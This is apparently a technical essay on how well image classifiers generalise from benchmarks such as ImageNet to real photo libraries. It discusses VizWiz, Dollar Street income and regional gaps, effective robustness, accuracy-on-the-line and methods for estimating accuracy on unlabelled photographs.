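Obstruction reduced accuracy the most, though VOLO's score has a standard error of nearly four points because only 169 photographs were obstructed. Rotation also reduced accuracy substantially, and this result is more reliable because it comes from over a thousand photographs. Rotation is less of a problem in a photo library if the phone has recorded each picture's orientation. Blur reduced accuracy much less, although it is one of the most common flaws.

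VOLO's accuracy on the clean photographs was still 27 points lower than on ImageNet, so visible flaws explain only a small part of the drop. However, some "clean" photographs had flaws, because a photograph counted as clean if two people saw no flaw, even if two others saw one. The clean and flawed groups together contain 1,995 more photographs than have any flaw records, so at least 1,995 photographs belong to both. If VOLO's accuracy on those was 51.8%, the same as on flawed photographs in general, its accuracy on the other clean photographs would be about 68%, still 19 points below its ImageNet score.

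Gurari and Akbarian Bafghi offer a partial explanation. In the 73 categories they could compare, photographs of the same kind of object varied more than ImageNet's, and ObjectNet's varied slightly more still. A classifier that has learned a narrow range of views of a table lamp may fail on a sharp, well-lit photograph of one taken from an unfamiliar angle.

Artificially blurring benchmark images is easy, but it is a poor substitute for testing on real bad photographs. Across the models, each extra point of accuracy on artificially blurred ImageNet images came with only 0.42 extra points on the blurred VizWiz photographs. Models trained to cope with altered images did no better on the blind photographers' pictures than their ImageNet scores would predict.

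More than half of the photographs with flaw records were badly framed. That is probably a larger share than in most photo libraries, because a sighted person can check the framing on the screen, take another picture and delete the first. The subjects are also unusual, because people photographed things they needed help identifying. Ten of the 200 categories appear in 56% of the photographs. A family library would also have a few very common subjects, but they would probably be people, pets and places.

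### Household objects by income and region

Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs from 63 countries, grouped under 291 topics such as beds, stoves and toothbrushes. It also records each household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices. Researchers can therefore test whether a classifier works equally well in different homes. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* that the households took and labelled the photographs themselves. This claim is worth confirming before treating the pictures as snapshots, because a visiting photographer would probably frame them more carefully.

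Siméoni and colleagues report accuracy by income and region for DINOv3 and two older self-supervised models, DINOv2 and SEERv2. They do not name the photo collection, but the income and region groups match Dollar Street's.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 76.3% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
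| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

DINOv3 was 21 points less accurate on photographs from low-income households than on those from high-income ones, and 14 points less accurate on photographs from Africa than on those from Europe. Most of the income gap is between low- and medium-income households. An average over the whole collection would therefore overstate accuracy for low-income households and understate it for high-income ones.

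Richards and colleagues found that models with better benchmark scores also did better on such photographs, but that the gains were smaller than on ObjectNet. They tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, which has 61,000 photographs of household objects from six regions. In lines fitted to the models' scores, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet corresponded to 1.46 points on ObjectNet but only 0.53 on Dollar Street. From the weakest models to the strongest, accuracy rose by 52 points on ObjectNet, 34 on GeoDE and 19 on Dollar Street.

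They also found that the gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street more than tripled between the weakest models and the strongest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European households as on African ones. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points. Some of this growth was unavoidable, since a model that gets nearly everything wrong in Europe can't do much worse in Africa. On GeoDE, the same model's gap was only 6.5 points, and ImageNet scores did not predict the gap's size. One possible reason is that GeoDE sorts photographs by region and not by income, so its African contributors may be better off than Dollar Street's poorest households.

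Siméoni and colleagues report that the income gap shrank from 27 points with SEERv2 to 21 with DINOv3, and the gap between Europe and Africa from 20 to 14. This seems to contradict the finding of a widening gap, but all three models were already close to 90% on the richest households, which left little room for improvement there. SEERv2 made 3.0 times as many errors on low-income households as on high-income ones, and DINOv3 made 3.3 times as many, so the gap did not narrow in relative terms. *STAMP* (2026) compares many models on 1,600 Dollar Street images from households with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month. Better models were more accurate for every income group, but they gained more points on the higher-income households.

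Some of the gap may come from the classifier's last layer. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only that layer on more representative photographs, and the regional gap shrank by more than two-thirds on both collections. This suggests that the other layers already extracted much of the information needed for classification. For a photo library, retraining one layer is far more practical than training a new model, but it requires labelled photographs from similar homes.

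### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in these first tests were trained on ImageNet's labels. Newer image-text models are trained on billions of captioned photographs and can classify images without any ImageNet training. Bolya and colleagues published the scores below in April 2025. The column headings give the number of classes in each test, and the sizes are parameter counts for the image encoder.

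| Model and size | ImageNet (1,000) | ImageNet-A (200) | ObjectNet (113) | ObjectNet (313) | Dollar Street (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder B, 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Perception Encoder G, 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 62.3% |
| SigLIP 2 B, 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 55.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| SigLIP 2 g, 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 78.1% | 59.3% |

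On ObjectNet's shared classes, the two large models score about 88%, roughly three points higher than on ImageNet. Near-copies in the training data are unlikely to explain this, given the earlier finding that LAION-400M contained none of ObjectNet's photographs, although Perception Encoder trained on a much larger collection. Some of the gain comes from the training method. Bolya and colleagues randomly cropped training images, varied their brightness and colour, and flipped some of them. In a smaller model, this raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. Further training on captioned videos, which show objects from changing angles, added about one point for the largest model.

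Accuracy has improved much less on Dollar Street than on ObjectNet. From the small SigLIP 2 model to the large one, it rose by 14.4 points on ObjectNet and 3.4 on Dollar Street. The difference was smaller for Perception Encoder, which gained 16.3 points on ObjectNet and 10.2 on Dollar Street. The pattern that Richards and colleagues found in 2023 therefore still held in 2025, but its strength depends on the model.

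DINOv3 scored 79.0% on ObjectNet and 86.9% on ImageNet-A when a single layer trained on ImageNet's labels produced its answers. Siméoni and colleagues tested other encoders the same way. Perception Encoder G scored 80.2% on ObjectNet, down from 88.2% without ImageNet training, while its ImageNet accuracy rose from 85.4% to 89.3%. SigLIP 2 also did worse on ObjectNet and better on ImageNet. The extra layer probably learned what ImageNet's photographs look like along with the names of their classes. The list of answers could also explain part of the difference, since the trained layer can choose from 1,000 classes unless the tester blocks those that ObjectNet lacks.

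ImageNet scores can be a poor guide to choosing a classifier for a photo library. The version of Perception Encoder that did better on ImageNet did worse on photographs taken at home. DINOv3's scores should not count against it when compared with the 88.2%, because it was only about one point behind Perception Encoder under the same method.

By August 2026, the best score on ImageNet-A had risen slightly. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes image-text models that use only part of the network for each patch of an image. The largest beat Perception Encoder G by 0.6 points on ImageNet-A, which puts it at 93.2%, although Perception Encoder G uses 1.7 times as many parameters for each image. The smallest scored 74.4% on ObjectNet, against 71.9% for the Perception Encoder model of similar size. All these scores are for image encoders, so they don't show how well the multimodal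 language models of late 2026 would do.

ImageNet-A is less informative about current models than it was about those of 2019. The best models now score higher than the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. ResNet-50 misclassified all of its photographs, but current models evidently have different weaknesses. A model with a high score has therefore overcome an older network's failures, but it could still fail in other ways on a photo library.

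Progress has also been uneven across types of training. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP that developers had adjusted to resist deliberate attacks. These versions averaged 34% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP models, and scored 32% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker naming something else. Misleading words are common at home, for example on a biscuit tin that now holds buttons.

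### Why the percentages are not comparable

Perception Encoder G scored seven points higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, even though ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen to be hard. But ImageNet-A's 200 classes are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000, which include similar dog breeds and pairs of synonyms.

Label errors also limit the ImageNet score. If about 12% of the original labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues estimated, a classifier could score above about 88% only by reproducing some of those errors. Perception Encoder G's 85.4% is close to that limit, so much of the remaining 14.6% may come from wrong labels.

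The two ObjectNet columns show the effect of the label space within one collection. Bolya and colleagues added the full test because the 113-class version favours models that are good at ImageNet's classes. With all 313 classes, accuracy fell by nine points for Perception Encoder G and by 13 points for InternVL-C, an older image-text model. The full test adds photographs of 200 more kinds of object and gives the classifier more ways to mislabel the original 113. These scores don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. The full test is more realistic for a photo library because people own many things that are not ImageNet classes.

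Dollar Street's test has only 58 classes, the fewest in the table, so it should be the easiest if nothing else differed. Its low scores mean that either the photographs are much harder or many of the labels don't match what a reasonable viewer would call the object. The scoring method also has a large effect. DINOv3 scored at least 69.6% for every income group, while Perception Encoder G scored 62.3% overall. The two models perform similarly on most other tests, so the gap probably reflects different scoring rules rather than a large advantage for DINOv3.

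### How much of the Dollar Street gap is labelling?

Dollar Street's labels often describe what a household uses an object for. One photograph from Malawi, under the topic "toothpaste", shows the charcoal a household uses to clean teeth. The topic "refrigerator" includes clay pots and cooler boxes. A classifier that answers "clay pot" names the object correctly but gets no credit. If such cases are more common in poorer homes, they will lower the scores for those homes even if the classifier recognises everything in them.

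In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled the collection. They first removed 21 subjective topics, leaving 270, and had GPT-4o describe the function of each. For example, it described "bed" as an object that provides a place to sleep. LLaVA captioned each photograph, and GPT-4 picked out the object in the caption that served the topic's function. The researchers corrected 1,458 object names by hand. GPT-4o compared the names with the original topics and found that, on average, 38% of the photographs in a topic had a name that didn't match it.

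The true rate of misleading labels could be quite different from 38%. If LLaVA mistakes a stove for a box, for instance, a correct label will look like a mismatch, and such mistakes are probably more common in photographs from poorer households, where vision models perform worse. The researchers had 21 people from seven countries check a sample of the work. These reviewers approved 90% of it, but they were judging whether the descriptions of functions fitted the photographs, not whether the object names were right.

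Nwatu and colleagues then tested whether describing the function would help CLIP find photographs from poorer homes. If a topic had 100 photographs, they took the 100 that CLIP matched most closely to the topic's name and calculated recall, the share that were correct. They then repeated the search with the description of the function. The gap in recall between richer and poorer households shrank by a median of 6 points. In the same test with SigLIP 2, it shrank by 11 points.

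However, searching by function gave lower overall recall than searching by topic name. A search for an object that cleans dishes, for example, returned plates and cutlery. The gap between richer and poorer households may therefore have shrunk partly because results got worse for the richer ones. Searches that combined the name and the function are better evidence that wording matters, because they found many more of the correct photographs from poorer homes and only slightly fewer from richer ones.

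These results do not show how much of the 21-point gap in DINOv3's accuracy comes from labels, because recall in a search and top-1 accuracy measure different things. Labels could in principle account for all of it. Suppose a classifier correctly names 90% of the objects in both rich and poor homes, but the official label is the object's ordinary name in 98% of photographs from rich homes and only 75% of those from poor ones. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the labels, it will score 88% for rich homes and 68% for poor ones. The 38% mismatch rate is an average across topics, so it cannot show whether the labels really differ nearly this much between rich and poor homes. To find out, somebody would have to record every acceptable name for each photograph and score the classifiers again by income.

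Some of the gap must have other causes. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled collection, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them in the class lists of seven widely used datasets. ImageNet had a class for only 8 of them, and 34 were in none of the seven lists. A classifier limited to ImageNet's classes can't name a calabash, however good the labels are. An image-text model can if the tester adds "calabash" to its list of candidate labels, but it may have been trained on few captions that mention one.

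For a private library, the owner's words are usually the right standard. Someone who sleeps on a straw mat and searches for "bed" wants to find the mat. A classifier that gives the object's usual name instead of the household's label has failed this owner, and a low Dollar Street score is a fair warning. If the owner only wants the objects named correctly, the same score understates the classifier's accuracy.

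### What the collections leave out

Dollar Street differs from a family's photographs in its purpose as well as its labels. It covers the same list of topics in many homes, so it has far more pictures of toothbrushes and stoves than most people would take. Holidays and birthday parties are more typical of a family's photo library, and a classifier that recognises stoves may not recognise what people photograph on those occasions.

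None of the three tests measures how a classifier handles photographs that contain none of the test's listed objects, such as portraits, scenic views and receipts. ObjectNet's workers photographed classes from a list, VizWiz-Classification kept only photographs in which people had found one of its categories, and Dollar Street's photographs belong to chosen topics. A score of 88% on ObjectNet therefore doesn't show how often a classifier would name an object that isn't there.

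## Comparing accuracy drops between models

The classifier that loses the least accuracy between ImageNet and a test such as ObjectNet may not be the best choice for a photo library. A program that guesses at random does equally badly on any two tests with the same number of classes, so its accuracy drop is zero. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a more realistic example. One model scores 80% on the source data and 75% on the shifted data, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, but the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

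Whether a 14-point drop is large depends on how much other models with 90% source accuracy lose. To find out, researchers test many models on both sets of images and look for a trend.

### Accuracy on the line

The usual scatter plot shows each model as a point, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical axis. A model with the same accuracy on both lies on the diagonal. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a trend that is straight in the middle of the plot has to bend near the top, so researchers rescale both axes. A common choice is the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. The step from 90% to 99% is more than twice as long as the step from 80% to 90%, which makes sense because it removes nine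 tenths of the remaining errors instead of half. Taori and colleagues use the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has a similar effect.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted them this way for many pairs of source and shifted data. On most pairs, the models lay close to a straight line. The table gives the R² of some of these lines. An R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line.

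| Source data and shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a replication of it | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 and from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras and cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

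Longer training, more source images or different settings moved a model along the line relating source accuracy to shifted accuracy, but seldom off it. The lines also lay well below the diagonal, so accuracy on the shifted data was predictable but clearly lower than on the source data.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, where classifiers detect tumours in tissue images. Its shifted data come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% source accuracy scored between about 50% (chance for two classes) and 95% at the new hospital.

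They offer a simple mathematical model of how a line can arise. An image is a list of d numbers, and the images of two classes scatter with spread σ around the averages μ and −μ. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and answers according to the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread by γ, and pushes the averages in some random direction. If d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so the push hardly affects the sum. This leaves

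Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, classifiers with source accuracies of 50%, 80%, 90% and 99% score 50%, 72.2%, 81.5% and 94.8% on the shifted data. Their accuracies drop by 0, 7.8, 8.5 and 4.2 points, although all four classifiers lie on the same line and the same shift affected them all.

The argument requires the spread of the images to keep its shape, and Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an R² of only 0.44 when they added noise that was independent in every pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Real photographs are much more complicated than this model, so it shows how a line can arise but can't be used to predict whether a given photo library will produce one.

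Mania and Sra have proposed another explanation, summarised in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022). They suggest that models' accuracies on the source and shifted data fall along a line if each image is about as likely to occur in one dataset as in the other, and if a weaker model seldom gets an image right that a stronger one gets wrong. The second condition is easy to check on any labelled photographs by comparing the models' answers on each one.

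### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, a tester can ask whether a model does better on the shifted data than its source accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues call the difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the source and shifted data, and β is the trend fitted to ordinary models. Suppose β(x) = Φ(0.9 × Φ⁻¹(x) − 0.4). The table applies this trend to two invented models.

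| | Source accuracy | Shifted accuracy predicted by the trend | Actual shifted accuracy | Accuracy drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 12.6 points | 0 |
| Model B | 70% | 52.9% | 57.0% | 13.0 points | +4.1 points |

Model B has the larger drop, but it lost less than the 17 points that a typical model with 70% source accuracy would lose, so it is the only one with effective robustness. Model A is still the better choice for the owner of a photo library because it is 20 points more accurate on the shifted photographs. Effective robustness is useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method helps with unfamiliar photographs beyond making the model better in general.

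Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method produces in a given model. The two can have opposite signs. On a test that scores the worst answer across nearly identical video frames, models trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for ResNet-50 models, this training lowered accuracy on the same test by an average of 8.5 points.

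### What the first large comparison found

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. Of these models, 86 had some feature meant to make them more robust, such as training on distorted images. These features gave little or no effective robustness on new sets of ordinary photographs, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Success with artificially altered images did not predict success with new photographs either. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and effective robustness to altered images was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

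Training on much more data was the only method that improved effective robustness on several tests, and the improvement was small. A network trained on 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images had no effective robustness. Training on smaller or larger parts of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so the variety of the additional images may have mattered more than their number.

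ImageNet-A behaved differently from the other tests because it was filtered to keep only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50, and a trend fitted to models on one side of the bend doesn't predict accuracy on the other.

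In 2021, CLIP scored far above the trend of ImageNet models on several shifted test sets. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly reduced its average robustness. In *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on large web collections had effective robustness, while those trained on ImageNet's own pictures with captions had none. Learning from captions is therefore not enough to produce this robustness, and the web images must contribute something. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP beat ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on the other kinds tested.

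### The baseline for web-trained models

All these comparisons use CLIP's ImageNet accuracy as the baseline. For a model trained on ImageNet, that is accuracy on source data, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, so ImageNet is somewhat shifted data for it. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy may therefore be low for a model of its quality. That would make its predicted accuracy on shifted data too low and its effective robustness too high.

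Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of source test can reverse which models seem more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the source test, but the ImageNet models did when the source test was held-out YFCC pictures.

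Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both source tests at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two, the prediction is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

where expit is the inverse of the logit and the researchers fit w₁, w₂ and b to many models. The line becomes a plane. For web collections, which have captions but no class labels, they made a source test by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. The table shows the average effective robustness of CLIP models that other groups had trained on LAION and that played no part in the fitting.

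| Shifted test set | Predicted from ImageNet accuracy alone | Predicted from ImageNet and LAION accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.7 points | +0.4 points |
| ObjectNet | +6.9 points | −1.4 points |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | +39.8 points | +7.5 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.9 points | −1.3 points |

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers. Using two source tests in the formula instead of one also improved its predictions for the new models. This improvement was not automatic, because adding a test guarantees an equal or better fit only for the models used to build the formula.

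The new formula makes the CLIP models' accuracy on sketches less surprising, but does not change it. Retraining experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues point to the same explanation, that CLIP does well on drawings because it trained on many of them.

The method also requires a test set from each model's training distribution, but many developers keep their training data secret. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be applied directly to such models. Effective robustness has no agreed baseline for these models, so whether one of them appears "more robust" than an ImageNet classifier depends on which source test the evaluator chose.

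### When higher source accuracy means lower shifted accuracy

The line can also slope downwards if models rely on spurious cues, such as the kitchen counters under a benchmark's teapots. A classifier that learns to recognise counters has higher source accuracy but does worse on photos of teapots in gardens.

Teney and colleagues found such cases in real data, including Camelyon17. They took ten networks already trained on its tissue images and retrained the last layer of each for different lengths of time. Among versions of the same network, those with higher source accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. Source accuracy differed little between these versions, so the team also trained versions that had to rely on different features from one another. These covered a wider range of source accuracy and clearly showed the downward trend, alongside an upward one. The team also found inverse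 relations of varying strength in four of five other datasets.

Earlier studies could miss this trade-off because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions trained for the same time, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Studies that compare one finished version of each network will usually produce similar plots. Leaderboards make the same comparison, so they may not show that a developer's last round of tuning raised the benchmark score but lowered accuracy on other photographs. For example, a layer trained on ImageNet made Perception Encoder G better on ImageNet but worse on ObjectNet.

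Wrong labels can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) added label noise with a probability of 0.5 to satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the answer, then trained more than 400 models on them. Among models that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The relation was still positive among models that had stopped training earlier or were too small to memorise every label, and when the labels were clean. They argue that a model can memorise a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image, and that a shift changes those details. In a simplified simulation, a larger training set made the problem worse.

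This much label noise is unusual. ImageNet's labels contain far fewer errors, and the ImageNet models that Miller and colleagues tested lay almost perfectly on a line. The result is therefore a better warning about small, carelessly labelled training sets, such as one that a photo library's owner might build from old folder names, than about ImageNet models.

### Subgroups hidden by the average

From one model to the next, accuracy can rise on a whole collection but fall on part of it. Suppose 80% of a library's photographs are well lit and 20% are dim. Model X classifies 90% of the well-lit photographs and 50% of the dim ones correctly, while Model Y classifies 82% of the well-lit ones and 60% of the dim ones correctly. X is more accurate overall, at 82% to 77.6%, but Y would be better for finding dim photographs, such as pictures of candlelit dinners.

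Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several datasets. They then used a search program to select the shifted images on which source and shifted accuracy had the lowest correlation across models. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below was about a quarter of the images in a set of wildlife photographs, and 30% in a test with five kinds of everyday object, which is the closest of their datasets to a photo library.

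A program that searches for a downward trend might find one by chance in any large collection, so the researchers checked each subset with models that were not used in the search. They also found that random subsets kept the upward trend and that the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no trend, so the selected images were not simply the hardest ones. But the check used the same images, and it is less clear that anyone could recognise such images in advance. Pleural conditions, one of the features that distinguished the X-ray subset, were only slightly more common there (68%) than in the full set (61%).

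Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The correlations support only a weaker claim. A correlation of −0.3 means that better models tend to do somewhat worse on those images, but the best model may still be far from the worst.

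### Rankings on a very different dataset

Models can keep the same ranking even when their accuracy changes a great deal. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this with a dataset made as different from ImageNet as they could manage at the same scale. ImageNot has 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet, with 1,000 web pictures each. A program chose the pictures by their captions, and nobody checked them. They trained six network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), with the same tuning budget for each.

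The six designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on AlexNet by roughly the same proportion. The best reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. Much of that difference probably comes from wrong labels, since captions often describe a picture's contents poorly. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that a benchmark should preserve rankings rather than scores, because adding random labels to a test changes every score without changing what the test measures.

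The experiment supports a narrower claim than it may seem to. Each design was trained on ImageNot before the test, whereas someone with a photo library usually applies an already trained classifier unchanged. The six designs also span ten years of progress and differ widely in accuracy, so their ranking was easier to preserve than that of five new models with accuracies within a percentage point of each other.

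### Two models on the same photographs

Two models with the same accuracy can fail on different photographs. If each gets 800 of 1,000 photographs right, both have an accuracy of 80%, but the number that both get right can be anything from 600, if they have no failures in common, to 800, if they fail on the same 200. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the models' results photograph by photograph.

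*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compares one model's answers on a clean image and an altered version of it. The paper sorts the pairs of answers into five groups: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, the same wrong answer twice, and two different wrong answers. The change in accuracy depends only on the second and third groups. If each contains 10% of the images, accuracy stays the same even though the model's answer has changed for at least a fifth of them. The same groups can be used to compare two models on the same photographs.

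Wei and colleagues also tested whether failures depend on the individual image. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it gave the correct class after artificial corruption. They then checked which of these images it got wrong once they were displayed on a screen and rephotographed. Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures, compared with 58% when ranked by the classifier's original confidence. When each image was given the score of another image from the same class, the ranking was little better than chance, so an image's class alone is not enough to predict whether the classifier will fail on it.

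Pairing also makes it easier to tell which of two models is better. Suppose Model A gets 400 of 500 photographs right and Model B gets 380. If one treats the two scores as independent, the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 2.6 points and could easily be chance. McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, ignores the photographs on which both models are right or both wrong. If only A is right on b photographs and only B is right on c, the test statistic is

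(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If A alone is right on 40 photographs and B alone on 20, the statistic is 6.7, so A is very probably better. If the numbers are 80 and 60, it is 2.9 and the question remains open, although the two accuracies are the same as before.

### What a leaderboard can tell the owner of a photo library

Models often rank in the same order on an unseen collection as on a public leaderboard if the gaps between them are large. If one classifier leads another by ten points on ImageNet and both had similar training, it will probably lead on family photographs too. A one-point lead is weak evidence that a model will do better on a new collection. When Shi and colleagues used a linear fit to predict ObjectNet accuracy from ImageNet accuracy for a mixture of ImageNet-trained and web-trained models, the R² was 0.85, but the predictions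 were off by an average of 2.9 points. The order is less reliable when the models were trained differently or when one sort of photograph dominates the collection.

A leaderboard seldom shows how accurate a model will be on another photo collection. For example, models lost far more accuracy on blind people's photographs than on ImageNetV2. The line relating accuracy on one collection to accuracy on another differs for each pair, and nobody knows in advance which line a particular library will follow. Finding it requires measuring the accuracy of several models on that library, which normally means labelling photographs, although *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate the line from how often models agree with one another.

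## Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

Several methods use the confidence a classifier gives with each answer to estimate its accuracy on photographs that nobody has labelled. The best-known method's estimates were off by an average of about one percentage point on new photographs and drawings of ImageNet's classes, but by an average of between 7 and 18 points on unfamiliar kinds of object within known classes.

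### What unlabelled photographs cannot settle

Garg and colleagues proved that a tester cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a photo library just from the source data's images and labels and the library's images, even when the tester knows exactly how often every possible image occurs in each. The tester also needs to make an assumption about how the library differs from the source data, and that assumption must leave only one possibility for the library's labels.

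The proof resembles Talwar's argument about two labelling rules. If two sets of labels both fit everything the tester knows, the tester can't tell from the classifier's answers which set is correct. So no method can work for every kind of shift, and each one depends on an assumption, stated or not.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves. Suppose a single number describes each photograph. Teapots scatter around −1 and kettles around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of the source photographs show teapots. The most accurate rule answers "kettle" above 0.69 and "teapot" below it, with an error of 11.2%. In the unlabelled library, the curve around −1 contains 20% of the photographs and the curve around +1 contains the other 80%.

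This could be label shift, where each class looks the same as before, or covariate shift, where a photograph of any given appearance is as likely to show a teapot as before. The table shows what each explanation implies, including for photographs scored 0.5, which the classifier labels as teapots.

| | Share of photographs at 0.5 that show teapots | Classifier's overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 60% | 11.2% |
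| Library under covariate shift | 60% | 18.9% |
| Library under label shift | 8% | 31.3% |

The two explanations fit the same unlabelled photographs but imply accuracies of 81.1% and 68.7%. Garg and colleagues state that every classifier's error rate differs between the two explanations, but they missed some exceptions because of a sign error in their derivation. For example, if the source data were half teapots and half kettles and the cut-off were at zero, the error rate would be 15.9% under both explanations.

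Examining the library more closely seldom reveals which explanation is right. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about classifiers that return a short list of possible labels. If the shift is unrestricted, labelled source data and unlabelled target images don't determine how long the lists must be, but a labelled sample from the target collection does.

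### Reweighting the source images

If the tester is willing to assume one type of shift, the labelled source images can stand in for the library. Each source image gets a weight that reflects how much more common its kind is in the library, and the weighted share of mistakes is the estimated error:

- under covariate shift: error = average over source images of [p_library(x) / p_source(x)] × [1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right]
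- under label shift: error = average over source images of [p_library(y) / p_source(y)] × [1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right]

Suppose 10% of the source photographs are dim, and the classifier gets 40% of the dim ones and 10% of the bright ones wrong. Its error on the source photographs is then 13%. If half of the library is dim, each dim source photograph gets a weight of 5 and each bright one a weight of 0.56, and the estimated error on the library is 25%.

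The first formula fails when a photograph resembles nothing in the source data. Its p_source(x) is zero, so no source image can be weighted to represent it. If a fifth of the library consists of underwater photographs and the source data have none, the estimate covers only the other four fifths. Accuracy on the underwater photographs could be anything from 0 to 100%, which leaves the overall figure uncertain by 20 percentage points. Photographs that are rare in the source data, but not absent, cause a milder problem, because a few heavily weighted images determine much of the estimate.

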